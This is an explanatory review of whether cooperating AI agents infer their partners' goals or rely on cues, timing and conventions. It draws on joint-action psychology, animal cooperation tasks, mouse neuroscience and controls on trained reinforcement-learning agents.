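# Do cooperating AI agents model their partners' intentions or rely on low-level cues?

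## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Cooperating AI agents are programs that act in a shared environment and succeed or fail together. They may run a kitchen in a cooking game, divide up landmarks to visit, or control different joints of one simulated robot. After training together, they often wait for each other, divide the work and synchronize their actions without being programmed to. Each agent may do this by forming an internal estimate of what its partner is trying to do and acting on it, or by relying on something simpler, such as the partner's distance, a fixed rhythm, or a habit the pair developed during training. The difference matters most when the partner changes, because a habit that suits one partner can fail immediately with another.

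Psychologists face the same problem with people. *Minimalist Social-Affective Value for Use in Joint Action* describes two people moving a table as a typical example. Ana and Ben, say, take hold of opposite ends, lift the table level, and carry it out of the room without a word. Their coordination looks like mutual understanding, and may be, but at least five different processes on Ana's side could have produced it.

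### Five explanations of one smooth lift

Ana might be following a solo routine. She grips the edge, counts two seconds and lifts, as she would if Ben were not there. If Ben has the same habit and grips the table at the same moment, it rises level. Ana has to represent only her own task and the passing of time. The routine fails when Ben's timing changes. If he stops to tie a shoelace, Ana lifts anyway and the table tips.

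A convention may require just as little attention to the partner, but it arises differently. Suppose Ana and Ben have moved furniture together for years, and Ana always walks backwards. Ben could have taken that role equally well, as long as their habits fit. Ana must represent her own part and when to do it, but not Ben's reasons for doing his. She will have trouble if she works with a stranger who also walks backwards. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, argue that AI agents that learn together often settle on such conventions, and that these can bypass both what the agents observe and what they remember.

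Ana could instead be responding to a low-level cue, lifting when she feels the table tilt. Her action then depends on Ben, but only through the tilt. She needs to register the current tilt and have a rule that links it to lifting. She does not need to regard Ben as someone with aims, or even as a person, since a winch at the far end would do just as well. Vesper, Butterfill and colleagues (2010), in *A minimal architecture for joint action*, make this point about two people lifting a picnic basket into a car. They propose that in basic cases the lifter represents the goal, her own task, and the fact that her task alone will not achieve the goal. They write this as "ME + X", where X can be another agent or some other force. If Ana relies on the cue, she fails when it disappears or misleads her, for instance when Ben tilts the table only to adjust his grip. She is also always slightly late.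 *Social cues to joint actions* holds that reaction alone is too slow for finely timed coordination, so partners have to predict each other.

An agent can also predict its partner's next action. Ana sees Ben bend his knees, expects him to lift in half a second, and times her own lift to coincide with his. She needs to connect what Ben has just done to what he will do next, but she still doesn't need to know what he wants. The simplest textbook case is "fictitious play", which Albrecht and Stone (2017) describe in their survey, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*. Each player counts how often the other has chosen each action and uses those frequencies as the forecast. Such forecasts can be very good in familiar situations, but they go wrong when the same movement is followed by a different action. Albrecht and Stone note that it can be hard to generalise from observed actions when the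 other agent's preferences are unknown.

Finally, Ana may have a partner model that includes Ben's hidden goal. She infers that Ben is heading for the van in the street, not the kitchen, and starts to turn the table before he turns. This requires an internal state with different possible values (van, kitchen), which she sets from indirect evidence and uses to choose her actions. The model helps her when circumstances change. If a bicycle blocks the hall, she can work out that Ben will go round by the garden, though she has never seen him do it. Her model can also be wrong in ways that a cue cannot, because Ben may have a destination she has not thought of or may change his mind without showing it.

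It is hard to tell from outside whether an observer is attributing a goal or only predicting an action. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* describes Jill, red-faced and in running clothes, filling a glass at the tap. An observer could infer that Jill is thirsty and so predict that she will drink, but an observer who had merely seen many people fill glasses would predict the same. Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, draw a distinction that also applies to machines. A behaviour reader applies rules to what it can see, whereas a mind reader represents an intervening variable, something unobserved that links the evidence to the prediction. They add that most non-verbal tests cannot tell the two apart.

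These five explanations are ordered by how much the agent has to represent about its partner, not by how well the agent performs. A solo routine may beat a partner model if the table is light and the route never varies, since a partner model takes effort and can be mistaken. More than one explanation can also be true at once. Ana may know that Ben wants the van and still time her lift by the tilt. *Joint Action* (Vesper, Abramova and colleagues, 2017) includes the felt push of the other person, prediction of the other's movement, a represented shared goal, and cultural rules about who takes more weight among the mechanisms that help two people carry a sofa. The question is testable because each explanation fails under a different disturbance. For example, delaying the partner disrupts a solo routine, while bringing in a partner from another team disrupts a convention.

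### How the agents learn and what they can remember

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes actions that led to more reward more likely. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action or a probability for each possible action. In the cooperative setting, all agents receive one shared reward (Amato, 2024, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*), but each sees only its own part of the world.

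Good teamwork is weak evidence that an agent models its partner, because the shared reward depends on what happens in the environment, such as how many soups the team delivers. Two policies that deliver the same soups earn the same reward, even if one tracks the partner's goal and the other acts on a fixed rhythm. Training will favour a partner model only where having one raises the reward, and even then training may not produce one.

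The policy is usually a neural network, a large set of simple units, each of which computes a number (its activity) from the numbers it receives. Some networks have no memory. They implement a reactive policy, which chooses each action from the current observation alone. Amato warns that reactive policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies that take past observations into account, but they do well when the current observation already contains what the agent needs. A recurrent network does have memory. At each time step it combines the new observation $o_t$ with its own previous internal activity $h_{t-1}$:

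$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The network chooses its action from the list of numbers $h_t$, called the hidden state. "Hidden" means only that the numbers are internal to the network, not that they stand for anything hidden in the partner.

Memory matters because a goal often shows only over time. One snapshot of Ben in the hallway fits both the van and the kitchen, but his last ten steps may show which he is heading for. A network also needs memory for the lower rungs of the ladder, such as counting two seconds or estimating a partner's speed from successive positions. Finding that an agent depends on its hidden state therefore rules out few of the rungs. A lack of memory is also weak evidence that an agent doesn't infer goals, because if the current observation includes the partner's velocity, a memoryless network may have all it needs to work out where the partner is going.

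### Intention, ability and belief

Philosophers disagree about what an intention is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) starts from three forms: an intention for the future, the further intention with which someone acts, and acting intentionally. Most recent work explains the last two through intention as a mental state, though followers of Elizabeth Anscombe resist this. Tests on AI agents require only a goal or plan that guides the partner's coming actions and that the other agent cannot observe directly.

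Ben's other hidden properties include his abilities and beliefs. He may be slow on stairs, or he may think the back door is open when it is locked. A partner model could include any of these properties, and all of them help Ana predict what he will do, but they require different inferences. Ana can estimate Ben's speed by keeping a running average of what she sees. To account for his false belief, she has to represent what he believes about the house separately from what she believes. An agent that can estimate a partner's speed may therefore be unable to track a partner's false beliefs.

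Researchers often motivate a study with one of these properties and then test another. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) introduce their subject through theory of mind, the human capacity to infer goals, beliefs, desires and intentions. But the property they vary and look for is ability, chiefly how often a partner can act on each of two kitchen tasks. Ability is a real hidden property, and they claim only partner modelling in their title, but the study is not evidence that agents represent what their partners want.

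*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) defines intentions as specific aims or goals, but labels the partner's intention as the landmark it has covered when the episode ends. The two will often match. But if the partner sets out for one landmark, finds it taken and settles for another, the label will be the second landmark, not the original aim. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning the partner its goal at the start, because the label is then correct whatever happens afterwards.

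### Present, used, and about a goal

Saying that a trained agent "represents its partner's goal" could mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the network contains information about the goal, that it uses that information, or that one of its internal states stands for the goal itself and not for something that correlates with it, such as the partner's position.

Researchers usually use a linear decoder to test whether an agent's hidden state contains information about its partner's goal. They run the agent through many episodes and record its hidden state together with the partner's true goal. For each possible goal, the decoder multiplies every unit's activity by a weight and adds up the results, then predicts the goal with the highest total. The researchers fit the weights on some episodes and check the predictions on others. With three equally common goals,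 random guessing is right a third of the time, so accuracy well above that means the hidden state carries information about the goal.

The decoder is deliberately simple because a powerful one could do the inference itself, and the result would be wrongly credited to the network. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with the eye in *Use and usability*, a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. The signals leaving the retina contain the information needed to identify an object, but they need much more processing before a linear decoder can read the object's identity. Linear decoding is therefore a rough test of whether a later stage could easily read the information. The test is rough because real networks can also perform nonlinear operations. When a linear decoder fails, the information may still be present in another form.

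When a decoder succeeds, the network may still not use the information it found. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat assuming otherwise as one of the basic errors in reading neural networks. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), which concerns systems that recognise the intent of drones, states formally that a decoder can recover a fact from a system's internal representation even when forcing that fact to be one thing or another makes no difference to the system's output. For a cooperating agent, the natural way to test whether the information is used is to change the internal state and watch the behaviour. A researcher might set some units to zero (silencing) or shift their activity towards the pattern that normally goes with another goal.

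Even a large effect on behaviour does not by itself show that an agent uses information about its partner's intentions. Silencing a group of units may ruin the agent's teamwork because those units helped to keep its movements steady. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates the problem with a street map of Toronto. Someone who mops up spilled milk with the map affects the milk without using the information that a person navigating by it would use. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish causal relevance from causal role, and ask researchers to say in advance which behaviour should change, how, and what should stay the same.

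We also need to know what the state represents, and correlation alone can't establish this, because a state correlates with many things at once. When Ben is walking to the van, he is usually getting closer to it, so a unit that tracks his position will also predict his goal, and a decoder will find the goal in it. Baker and colleagues give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. From correlation alone, such a cell could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects, or a bit of texture.

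### Measuring what is left once the cues are known

Information theory gives a way to state the problem exactly. The mutual information between two variables measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Tessera and colleagues use it to measure how far agents' actions depend on their observations and their memory. For variables with separate values, one way to write it is:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{y} p(y) \sum_{x} p(x \mid y)\,\log\frac{p(x \mid y)}{p(x)}$$

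The fraction compares the probability of a value of $X$ once $Y$ is known with its probability before. When the variables are independent, the fraction always equals one, so its logarithm and the sum are both zero. If Ben is equally likely to want the van or the kitchen, and some state in Ana always matches his choice, the mutual information is one bit (with logarithms to base 2), which is enough to answer one yes-or-no question.

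Conditional mutual information asks how much one variable tells about another when a third is already known. Write $H$ for the agent's hidden state, $G$ for the partner's goal and $C$ for the partner's visible cues, such as position and speed. Then

$$I(H;G \mid C) = I(H,C;G) - I(C;G)$$

The right-hand side is the information about the goal in the hidden state and the cues together, minus the information in the cues alone. If the hidden state only copies the partner's position, the result is zero, however well a decoder performs. A matched-cue test is an experiment aimed at the same quantity, and it varies only the goal while keeping the partner's visible cues the same.

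The result depends on what $C$ includes. A memoryless network computes its activity from the current observation, so if $C$ is that whole observation, the result must be zero, leaving aside any random noise in the network. In a recurrent network the result can be positive, but the extra information must have come from earlier observations and may be only a memory of the partner's path. Adding all past observations to $C$ would rule that out, but it would also return the result to zero, because the network has no other source of information. Inferring a goal only reorganizes evidence the agent has already received, so it adds no information about the goal. A positive value can therefore rule out the partner's current position as the full explanation, but it cannot by itself distinguish a remembered path from an inferred goal.

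To separate those, a researcher has to compare the state across situations. A state that represents the van should look similar whether Ben approaches through the hall or the garden, and should differ between two similar paths once there is evidence that they lead to different places. The agent must also act on that same state. If a researcher decodes the goal from one set of units and disrupts cooperation by silencing another, the two findings together are not evidence for a partner model. The strongest evidence would be a single state that tracks the goal through changes of path and position. Switching that state from "van" to "kitchen" would also have to make the agent act as it would with a partner who really was going to the kitchen.

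## Controls developed in experiments on people and animals

Researchers who study people and animals can rarely change an internal state directly, so they change the situation instead. They replace the partner with an object, delay the partner's arrival, hide the partner, or change who gets the reward. One change usually affects several things at once, so it is easy to attribute the result to the wrong one.

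### Replacing the partner with an object

The joint Simon task grew out of a test for one person. She hears high and low tones, some from her left and some from her right, and presses the right key for a high tone and the left key for a low one. The tone's location is irrelevant, but she responds faster when it comes from the same side as the correct key. This difference in reaction time is the Simon effect. If she has only one key and responds to only one of the tones, the effect usually disappears, because she no longer has to think of her key as "left" or "right".

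Natalie Sebanz, Günther Knoblich and Wolfgang Prinz split a task of this kind between two people, each with one key. In *Representing others' actions* (2003), participants did the same half of the task alone and next to another person. The effect appeared only when the other person was there, and it was similar to the one found when a single person works both keys. The researchers concluded that people represent others' actions in a way that is functionally equivalent to how they represent their own. This is surprising because the two people take turns and have nothing to coordinate. In *Your Task is my Task*, the researchers proposed that people build others' tasks into their own action plans even when coordination isn't required. On this reading, the effect reveals a fairly rich partner model, which includes the rule for when the other person should act.

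In *The (Not So) Social Simon Effect*, Dolk, Hommel and colleagues (2013) proposed an explanation of the social Simon effect that does not require people to represent their partner's task. On this account, called referential coding, a person represents her own key press by its perceivable features, such as its speed, its click and its location on the left. When nothing else is happening, no feature matters more than the others. When something nearby also moves or clicks, she has to distinguish her own action from that event, and location distinguishes them best. She therefore codes her press as "left", and a tone from the left then speeds it up. The other event can be a partner's key press, but anything that attracts enough attention should produce the effect, and a Japanese waving cat and a ticking metronome both did.

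The other evidence is mixed. *The joint Simon effect* (Dolk, Hommel and colleagues, 2014) reviews an experiment in which the two participants crossed hands, so that the person on the left worked the right key. The effect depended on where the keys were rather than where the participants sat. Patients with damage near the temporoparietal junction, who failed tests of attributing beliefs to others, still showed the effect. But social factors also matter. In one study, participants always worked with a computer but showed the effect only when they believed their unseen partner was a person. Competition and intimidating partners weakened or abolished the effect. Dolk and colleagues argue that the more another event resembles one's own action, the harder it is to tell the two apart, and the more weight people give to location.

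That explanation may be too flexible. Puffe, Dittrich and Klauer (2017), in *The influence of the Japanese waving cat*, point out that nobody has properly defined what makes an object "sufficiently salient". Without a definition, a supporter can call any object that fails to produce the effect insufficiently salient. In *When a Social Experimenter Overwrites Effects of Salient Objects*, participants showed a Simon effect whether or not the cat was there, so the cat made no visible difference. *The joint Simon effect depends on perceived agency, but not intentionality* takes a position between the two camps, that the effect depends on whether the other action seems to come from an agent, but not on whether the agent seems to intend it.

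The cat experiments show that the effect can arise without a co-actor, so finding it isn't enough to show that someone has a partner model. They don't rule out that people sometimes represent a co-actor's task. The effect also appears early in childhood, which suggests that it takes little reasoning. Psychologists had thought that it emerged at about age four, although several nonhuman primates show it. In *To Merge or not* (2026), 38 children aged two to four took a nonverbal version of the test that had already been used on primates. They showed the effect too, and it was strongest in the youngest.

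### Remembering what the partner was looking for

The joint Simon task concerns the partner's action. In *What's Yours Is Mine*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people also track a partner's goal. Two strangers sat at one screen and searched the same grid of small pictures, one for animals and the other for plants. Each pressed a key to report whether a target was present, and a trial succeeded only if both were right. They then went to separate rooms for a surprise memory test, in which they judged whether each picture had appeared during the search.

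Participants recognised 79% of the old pictures from their own category, 54% from their partner's and 29% of the distractors, which neither person was looking for. A second experiment with vehicles, clothing and household utensils gave 70%, 76% and 44%. Participants were about equally good at rejecting new pictures from all the categories, so they were not just answering "yes" to anything from the partner's category. The effect on search time was less consistent, with a partner's target adding 172 milliseconds in the second experiment but making no significant difference in the first.

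Because the participants knew the categories, priming could also explain the results. Someone who has just heard the word "plants" may notice plants whether or not anyone is looking for them. A reviewer raised this objection, and Li and colleagues replied that priming should help a participant's own category and the partner's equally, whereas their results for the two differed. In the second experiment, however, the difference was not significant. Even a clear difference would not answer the objection, because people respond to their own targets, which gives them another reason to remember those targets.

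A solo condition in which the second category is named but assigned to nobody would help. *Does implicit mentalizing involve the representation of others' mental state content?* describes a related design. Participants respond to the colour of animal silhouettes, either alone or with a partner who handles the other colour, and then take a surprise memory test. If memory for the other colour improves only when a partner handles it, mere exposure can't explain the improvement.

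Li and colleagues also brought a third group of pairs back after three days. These participants still recognised more of their partner's pictures than distractors (63% against 45%), though they had already taken the same recognition test once. They searched faster than on the first day when they swapped categories, but no pairs kept their original categories, so practice could explain the gain.

Even if the memory advantage is real, it concerns a goal that participants already knew. It may show that people remember a partner's goal even when they don't need to, but it doesn't show that they can infer a goal from behaviour.

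### Making the partner arrive late

Unlike these two experiments, the loose-string task requires partners to time their actions to fit each other's. Satoshi Hirata developed the task for chimpanzees. A single string runs through loops on a platform of food, with both ends within the animals' reach. If two animals pull both ends together, the platform slides towards them, but if one pulls alone, the string slips out of the loops and the food stays where it is.

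Two animals released together can succeed without taking each other into account, because each may simply run to the food and pull, and they arrive at the same moment. The experimenter therefore releases one animal first. To succeed, that animal has to wait for its partner. If it ignores the partner and pulls at once, it loses the string.

Amanda Seed, Nicola Clayton and Nathan Emery (2008) found in *Cooperative problem solving in rooks* that eight rooks quickly solved the basic task without training. However, the rooks did not wait when their partner was late, and they showed no preference between a platform that one bird could work and a platform that needed two. The failure to wait could reflect poor self-control, since a hungry bird may know that it needs help and still be unable to leave the string alone, but the choice between platforms required no waiting. Their teamwork looks much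 like Ana's solo routine of counting two seconds and lifting.

In *Elephants know when they need a helping trunk in a cooperative task* (2011), Joshua Plotnik, Richard Lair and colleagues tested Asian elephants on a heavier version with a rope around a sliding table. The elephants did wait, holding back for up to 45 seconds until a delayed partner arrived. In a further control, the partner was present but could not reach its end of the rope, and the elephants largely gave up pulling. This shows that they were not simply pulling whenever another elephant was beside them. They could still have been following the rule "pull when another elephant has hold of the rope", which an animal can learn by trial and error without any idea of what the other elephant wants.

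One young female elephant put her foot on her end of the rope and let her partner do all the pulling. The table still moved, because a rope pinned at one end cannot slip out. She evidently knew something about how the apparatus worked, though she still depended on a partner who pulled. An experimenter using the usual measure, the number of tables retrieved, would have recorded two elephants pulling together.

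### Mice that must poke together

In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) combined several controls in one set of experiments on mice, and also trained artificial agents on a similar task. Two thirsty mice occupied neighbouring compartments separated by a transparent, perforated divider. Each compartment had a nose-poke port at one end and a water port at the other. Each mouse first learned alone that poking brought water. Then both mice received water only if they poked within a set time of each other. This window was 3 seconds for the first five daily sessions, 1.5 seconds for the next ten and 0.75 seconds for the last fifteen.

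A trial was correct if both mice poked within the window and a miss if only one did. Two busy mice will sometimes coincide by luck, so the researchers compared each pair with a chance level:

$$\text{cooperation index} = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{misses}} - \text{the same ratio after shuffling}$$

To estimate chance performance, they left one mouse's pokes in place and cut the other's session into stretches, each running from one correct poke to the next. They shuffled these stretches, recounted the correct trials and misses, and averaged the counts over 1,000 shuffles. Of the 38 trained pairs, 76% did better than chance. Of those, 41% (12 pairs) were high performers, scoring more than four standard deviations above chance. The high performers did not poke more often than the other pairs, so poking more does not explain their success.

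Jiang and colleagues argue that mice relying on timing alone would do no better than their shuffled data. That holds if the mice keep a perfectly regular rhythm or keep time independently of each other, but it may not hold if each reward restarts both animals' timing. Suppose two mice ignore each other but both return to the port about ten seconds after drinking, and they happen to coincide after gaps of 8, 12, 10 and 9 seconds. Their joint pokes fall at 8, 20, 30 and 39 seconds. If one mouse's gaps are shuffled to 12, 10, 9 and 8, its pokes fall at 12, 22, 31 and 39 seconds, and only the last still matches the other mouse's. The pair therefore scores well above its shuffled data using timing alone.

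The divider experiment tests for solo routines better than the shuffle does. In a single session, ten trained pairs of mice worked with a transparent divider, then a solid, opaque one, then the transparent one again. Behind the opaque divider they made fewer correct pokes and more misses, and their performance was no longer above chance. Joint pokes still brought water to both mice at once, so a solo routine restarted by the reward should have kept working. The drop in performance is therefore good evidence against solo routines and against any convention based on timing alone.

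The opaque divider blocked more than sight, though. Because it was solid, it also stopped the mice from touching noses through the holes and probably let less scent through. A sudden new wall may also unsettle a trained animal. The main limitation is that the result shows only that mice need information from their partner, which would be true whether they follow a cue or infer a goal. A useful control would have been a light that came on whenever the hidden partner reached its port. If the light alone had restored cooperation, that would have shown that a simple cue was enough.

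Rats depend on their partners in a similar way. In *A Novel Cooperative Behavior Assay in Rats Reveals Distinct Social Coordination Strategies*, pairs that had to coordinate while foraging did worse when deprived of sensory cues. The researchers also simulated foragers with and without information about the partner. The simulation without this information is a more demanding baseline than shuffling, because it can show how well an animal could do by learning the task and ignoring its partner.

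Jiang and colleagues next tested whether mice side by side would coordinate without being rewarded for it. In ten new pairs, each mouse earned water for its own pokes, whatever its neighbour did, and the cooperation index was no different from chance. This rules out the idea that mice copy their neighbours spontaneously, or that the cage setup produces coincidences that look like cooperation. It does not rule out a learned cue, because poking when the other mouse was near earned no extra water here, so the mice had no reason to learn that rule.

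The one-sided condition was meant to rule out copying. The first mouse earned water by poking on its own, while the second earned it only by poking within the time window of the first mouse's poke. If following the other mouse were enough, the second mouse should have succeeded. In ten pairs it did not, and its index was also no different from chance. Jiang and colleagues conclude that cooperation in the ordinary task does not come from mimicry or following the partner's social cues.

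The result does not support such a broad conclusion, because the one-sided task changes the first mouse's behavior as well as the rule. In the ordinary task, each mouse has a reason to wait for the other, and after a success both go to drink and return at about the same time. In the one-sided task, the first mouse has no reason to wait. It also gets a drink after pokes that earn the second mouse nothing, so the two soon stop returning at the same time. A mouse that poked whenever its partner settled beside the port might do well with a partner that waits but badly with one that pokes on arrival. The experiment shows that following an indifferent partner is hard. To exclude cue-following, the researchers would have to keep the first mouse's movements as they are in ordinary cooperation and remove only its stake in the outcome.

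### What the mice were tracking

The mice's behaviour suggests that they relied on cues. Over training they spent more time waiting, which the researchers defined as staying near the port for more than 1.5 seconds without poking until the partner arrived. They also had 159% more nose-to-nose interactions just before a poke. Both behaviours almost disappeared when the divider was opaque. Waiting fell partly because it counted only if the mouse had approached the divider at least once, and the mice approached an opaque divider less. Still, a mouse that holds back while its partner is away and pokes once the partner comes near is adjusting to the partner's position as well as keeping time.

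Recordings from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain involved in social decisions, fit the same description. Jiang and colleagues recorded 12,798 neurons in 17 pairs of mice. Some neurons responded to the mouse's own distance from the port and others to its partner's. When the opaque divider separated the mice, the share of neurons tracking the partner's position fell by 76%, while the share tracking the mouse's own position fell by 23%. Mice with a larger share of neurons tracking the partner also cooperated better, though this accounted for only about 18% of the variation between animals. The share tracking a mouse's own position had no such relationship with cooperation.

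A decoder could also distinguish trials in which a mouse correctly held back from trials in which it poked too early, using activity from 1.5 to 0.5 seconds before the poke. The partner was arriving in the first kind of trial and absent in the second, so the decoder may have detected either a decision about the partner or just the partner's position.

Silencing the region impaired cooperation. A drug that inhibited its neurons reduced the mice's correct trials without affecting their general movement or their preference for company over an empty cup. Using light to silence the region for one second before the pokes lowered success, but silencing it for one second afterwards made no difference. The region therefore matters at the moment when the mice coordinate. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they silenced neurons there in general, so the role of the neurons that represent the partner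 remains to be tested.

None of these experiments could have revealed a representation of the partner's goal, because the goal hardly varied. The partner was always a thirsty mouse that wanted water from the same place. The researchers came closest to varying the goal when they let one mouse drink freely beforehand. That mouse poked much less and the pair failed, but its motivation and visible behaviour had changed together.

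A second group's findings go beyond position. *Asymmetric prefrontal representations for leader–follower dynamics* (2026), published in *Nature* in August, describes mice that settled into leader and follower roles without training in either. An earlier version, *Asymmetric Social Representations in the Prefrontal Cortex for Cooperative Behavior*, gives more detail. Pairs foraged together, and their roles were stable enough to predict how fast they learned. Disrupting the medial prefrontal cortex impaired cooperation, especially when the follower's was disrupted, and changed how much weight the animals gave to their own cues and to their partner's.

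The same region encoded what the researchers call an egocentric social value map of the partner's position. "Egocentric" means that the map represents the partner's position relative to the mouse, such as ahead or to the left, rather than as a fixed spot in the arena. "Value" means that the map includes an estimate of how good each partner position is for the mouse. The researchers estimated these values by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the values that would make an animal's choices sensible, and could then decode them from brain activity. A separate conference abstract, *Dissecting the Neurocognitive Architecture of Joint Action*, also reports egocentric coordination, which showed up when experimenters kept pairs of mice together but swapped their places.

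A value map is more than a low-level cue, because the same distance can have a different value for a leader than for a follower. But a mouse could build one from experience alone, by learning which arrangements of the two animals tend to lead to food. It would then know how much its partner's position matters without representing where its partner is trying to go.

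## Behavioural controls on trained agents

Researchers can control exactly what information a simulated agent receives about its partner, which is difficult in experiments with mice. Jiang and colleagues trained ten pairs of artificial agents on a grid version of the nose-poke task and ran similar controls on them.

### The nose-poke task on a grid

A barrier divides an 8-by-8 grid into two areas of 4 by 8 squares, one for each agent. Each area has a nose-poke port in the top half and a water port in the bottom half. At every step an agent moves one square up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. It pokes or drinks by entering the port's square. A trial is correct if both agents poke within two steps of each other. The ports move to new random squares only after a correct trial.

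Training had two phases of about 16 million steps each. In the first, each agent earned reward for its own poking and drinking, whatever the other did. In the second, only joint pokes paid:

$$\text{reward} = 4N_{\text{correct}} - 0.5N_{\text{miss}} - 0.1N_{\text{step}}$$

Here $N_{\text{correct}}$ counts joint pokes followed by drinking, $N_{\text{miss}}$ counts pokes that the partner did not match, and $N_{\text{step}}$ counts all other steps. The solo phase used the same formula without the penalty for misses, and counted an agent's own completed trials. The penalty for waiting is small. An agent that arrives early loses as much by poking alone as by waiting five steps, and a ten-step wait loses it only one of the four points at stake.

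Each agent has its own recurrent network of 256 units, and the two networks share no weights. The hidden state feeds two outputs, one that sets the probabilities of the five actions and one that estimates future reward. The input contains the coordinates of the agent and its partner, the positions of both nose-poke ports, and the position of the agent's own water port. It does not directly include the partner's intentions, but the current input is enough to calculate how far the partner is from its nose-poke port.

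### Fixed paths, chance and separate rewards

Moving the ports rules out fixed paths. An agent that always walked four squares up and two left would soon miss its port. Shared timing is harder to rule out, because the ports change after each success, which gives both agents a common starting signal. Any two squares on one side of the barrier are at most ten steps apart, so two agents that counted out the same long enough interval after each change could poke together without noticing each other, though they would spend some steps idle.

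Jiang and colleagues also compared the agents' share of correct pokes with a shuffled version, as they had with the mice. The share rose well above chance during training, so the correct pokes were not just coincidences between two agents that poked often. As with the mice, the agents could still be relying on a shared clock, because a joint success can restart both agents' timing.

Two agents' actions can be statistically linked even when neither agent is responding to the other. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of predators to chase prey on a grid. Each predator chose the action with the highest learned value. In one version, it broke ties by taking the first action on a list, which was "move right". Ties were common on the larger grid, so both predators often moved right together. Their moves were more statistically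 dependent than those of predators that broke ties at random, yet they gained nothing from hunting as a pair.

In the solo phase of the nose-poke task, agents did not need each other, and when one poked, the other could be almost anywhere in its area. In the cooperative phase, the other was on average less than one step from its port. The cooperating agents also poked closer together in time than they drank, so their timing diverged on the way to the water and converged again at the ports. The grid layout cannot explain this because it was the same in both phases.

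However, the two phases came one after the other, so the cooperating agents had also received twice as much training. Extra solo training seems unlikely to make agents poke together, but it could change other things, such as how strongly a network's activity reflects the partner's position. A better comparison would be with a second group of agents given another 16 million steps of solo training.

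In another test, one agent received random rewards that had nothing to do with poking, while its partner's rewards stayed the same. The partner learned to poke alone, but the pair never learned to coordinate. This shows that both agents' rewards must depend on poking for coordination to develop. It is little evidence about whether agents model their partners, because the randomly rewarded agent had no reason to visit its port, which left its partner nothing to coordinate with.

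### Removing the partner from the input

Jiang and colleagues removed the partner's coordinates from the input of trained agents, first for one member of a pair and then for both. The cooperating agents made far fewer correct pokes, while agents from the solo phase did as well as before. If the cooperating agents had coordinated only by timing, the removal should not have affected them, so this is evidence that they used their partner's position.

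The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because the networks never received input with the partner's coordinates missing during training. If the missing coordinates are replaced with zeros, for example, the network may in effect receive the position of a partner stuck in a corner. An agent that waits for distant partners would then wait forever, even if it could have done reasonably well by timing its actions. The solo agents are only a weak check on this problem, because their training gave them no reason to use the partner's coordinates, and unfamiliar values would therefore do them little harm.

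Training new agents without the partner's coordinates avoids the problem, because the networks can adapt to the input they have. These agents learned to poke and drink, but not to cooperate. They could still have coordinated using the shared clock, because they could see the ports move, so the result shows only that training did not find that solution. In a different task, Tessera and colleagues found that agents with neither observations nor memory learned successful conventions.

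Removing a partner's coordinates doesn't always remove all information about it. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained agents that could not see their partner but could still learn about its ability from what happened in the kitchen.

Other researchers have tried the reverse and added information about the partner. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tests agents meant to adapt to a new teammate from experience, without changing their weights. Giving them the teammate's true actions as an extra input did not help them adapt, and their scores stayed flat from episode to episode. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), pairs of language-model agents were sometimes slower when each was shown its partner's state. With the larger model and a limited view of the surroundings, the two agents made their first successful pickups after 1,220 and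 1,550 steps, compared with 909 and 1,100 without that information. Agents may therefore fail to make good use of the information they receive about their partners.

### Delaying and replaying the partner

A researcher can also leave the input intact and change what the partner does. Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues (2026), in *When Will You Hand It Over?*, did this with a simulated humanoid robot that takes a parcel from a partner's hand. The robot and its partner learned together in two separate training runs. With its own partner, the robot succeeded in 95% of handovers in one run and 87% in the other. When the researchers made the partner start one second late and changed nothing else, success fell to 6% and 34%, respectively.

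During training, the robot's partner always started at once, so the robot learned when and where the parcel would arrive. When the partner started late, the robot had enough information to detect the delay, because its input included the position of the partner's hand and its network had a memory. But in the first run, its hand was already 42% closed when the parcel arrived, and it formed a stable grasp in 13% of episodes, down from 99%. Removing the partner's small corrections of position or tilt had almost no effect, and preventing it from slowing down for the robot lowered the success rate by only a few percentage points. Because the researchers changed one property at a time, they could identify timing as the main problem.

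Khoshnazar and colleagues then continued training with a random delay of up to a second, which the robot could not observe directly. Success with a one-second delay rose to 94% and 89%. A control group with the same amount of extra training but no delays reached only 28% and 34%, so the extra training alone cannot explain the improvement. The two phases of the nose-poke experiment lack this kind of comparison. They also repeated the delay training with a partner that no longer learned and got similar results, so the improvement came from the robot rather than from a partner that had learned to accommodate it.

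The retrained robot depends on its partner, but it may need only a low-level cue, the moment the hand starts to move. The same caution applies to a further experiment with two kinds of partner. The first kind released the parcel only after the robot had pulled it a few centimetres. The second waited until the robot had carried at least half the weight and held still for a moment. The robot could not see which kind it had. After training with both, it succeeded with the first kind in 89% of episodes in both runs, and with the second in 79% in one run and 88% in the other. A single routine of holding still and then pulling would satisfy both kinds, so the robot could have succeeded without working out what each one required.

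*MAWAM* (2026) describes a delay test with robot arms that pass a shoe from one to the next. The researchers held one arm still for 16 control steps partway through. The coordinated system still succeeded in 99% of episodes, while agents that acted independently succeeded in 44%. Here too, the receiving arm could succeed by reacting to the other arm's visible progress.

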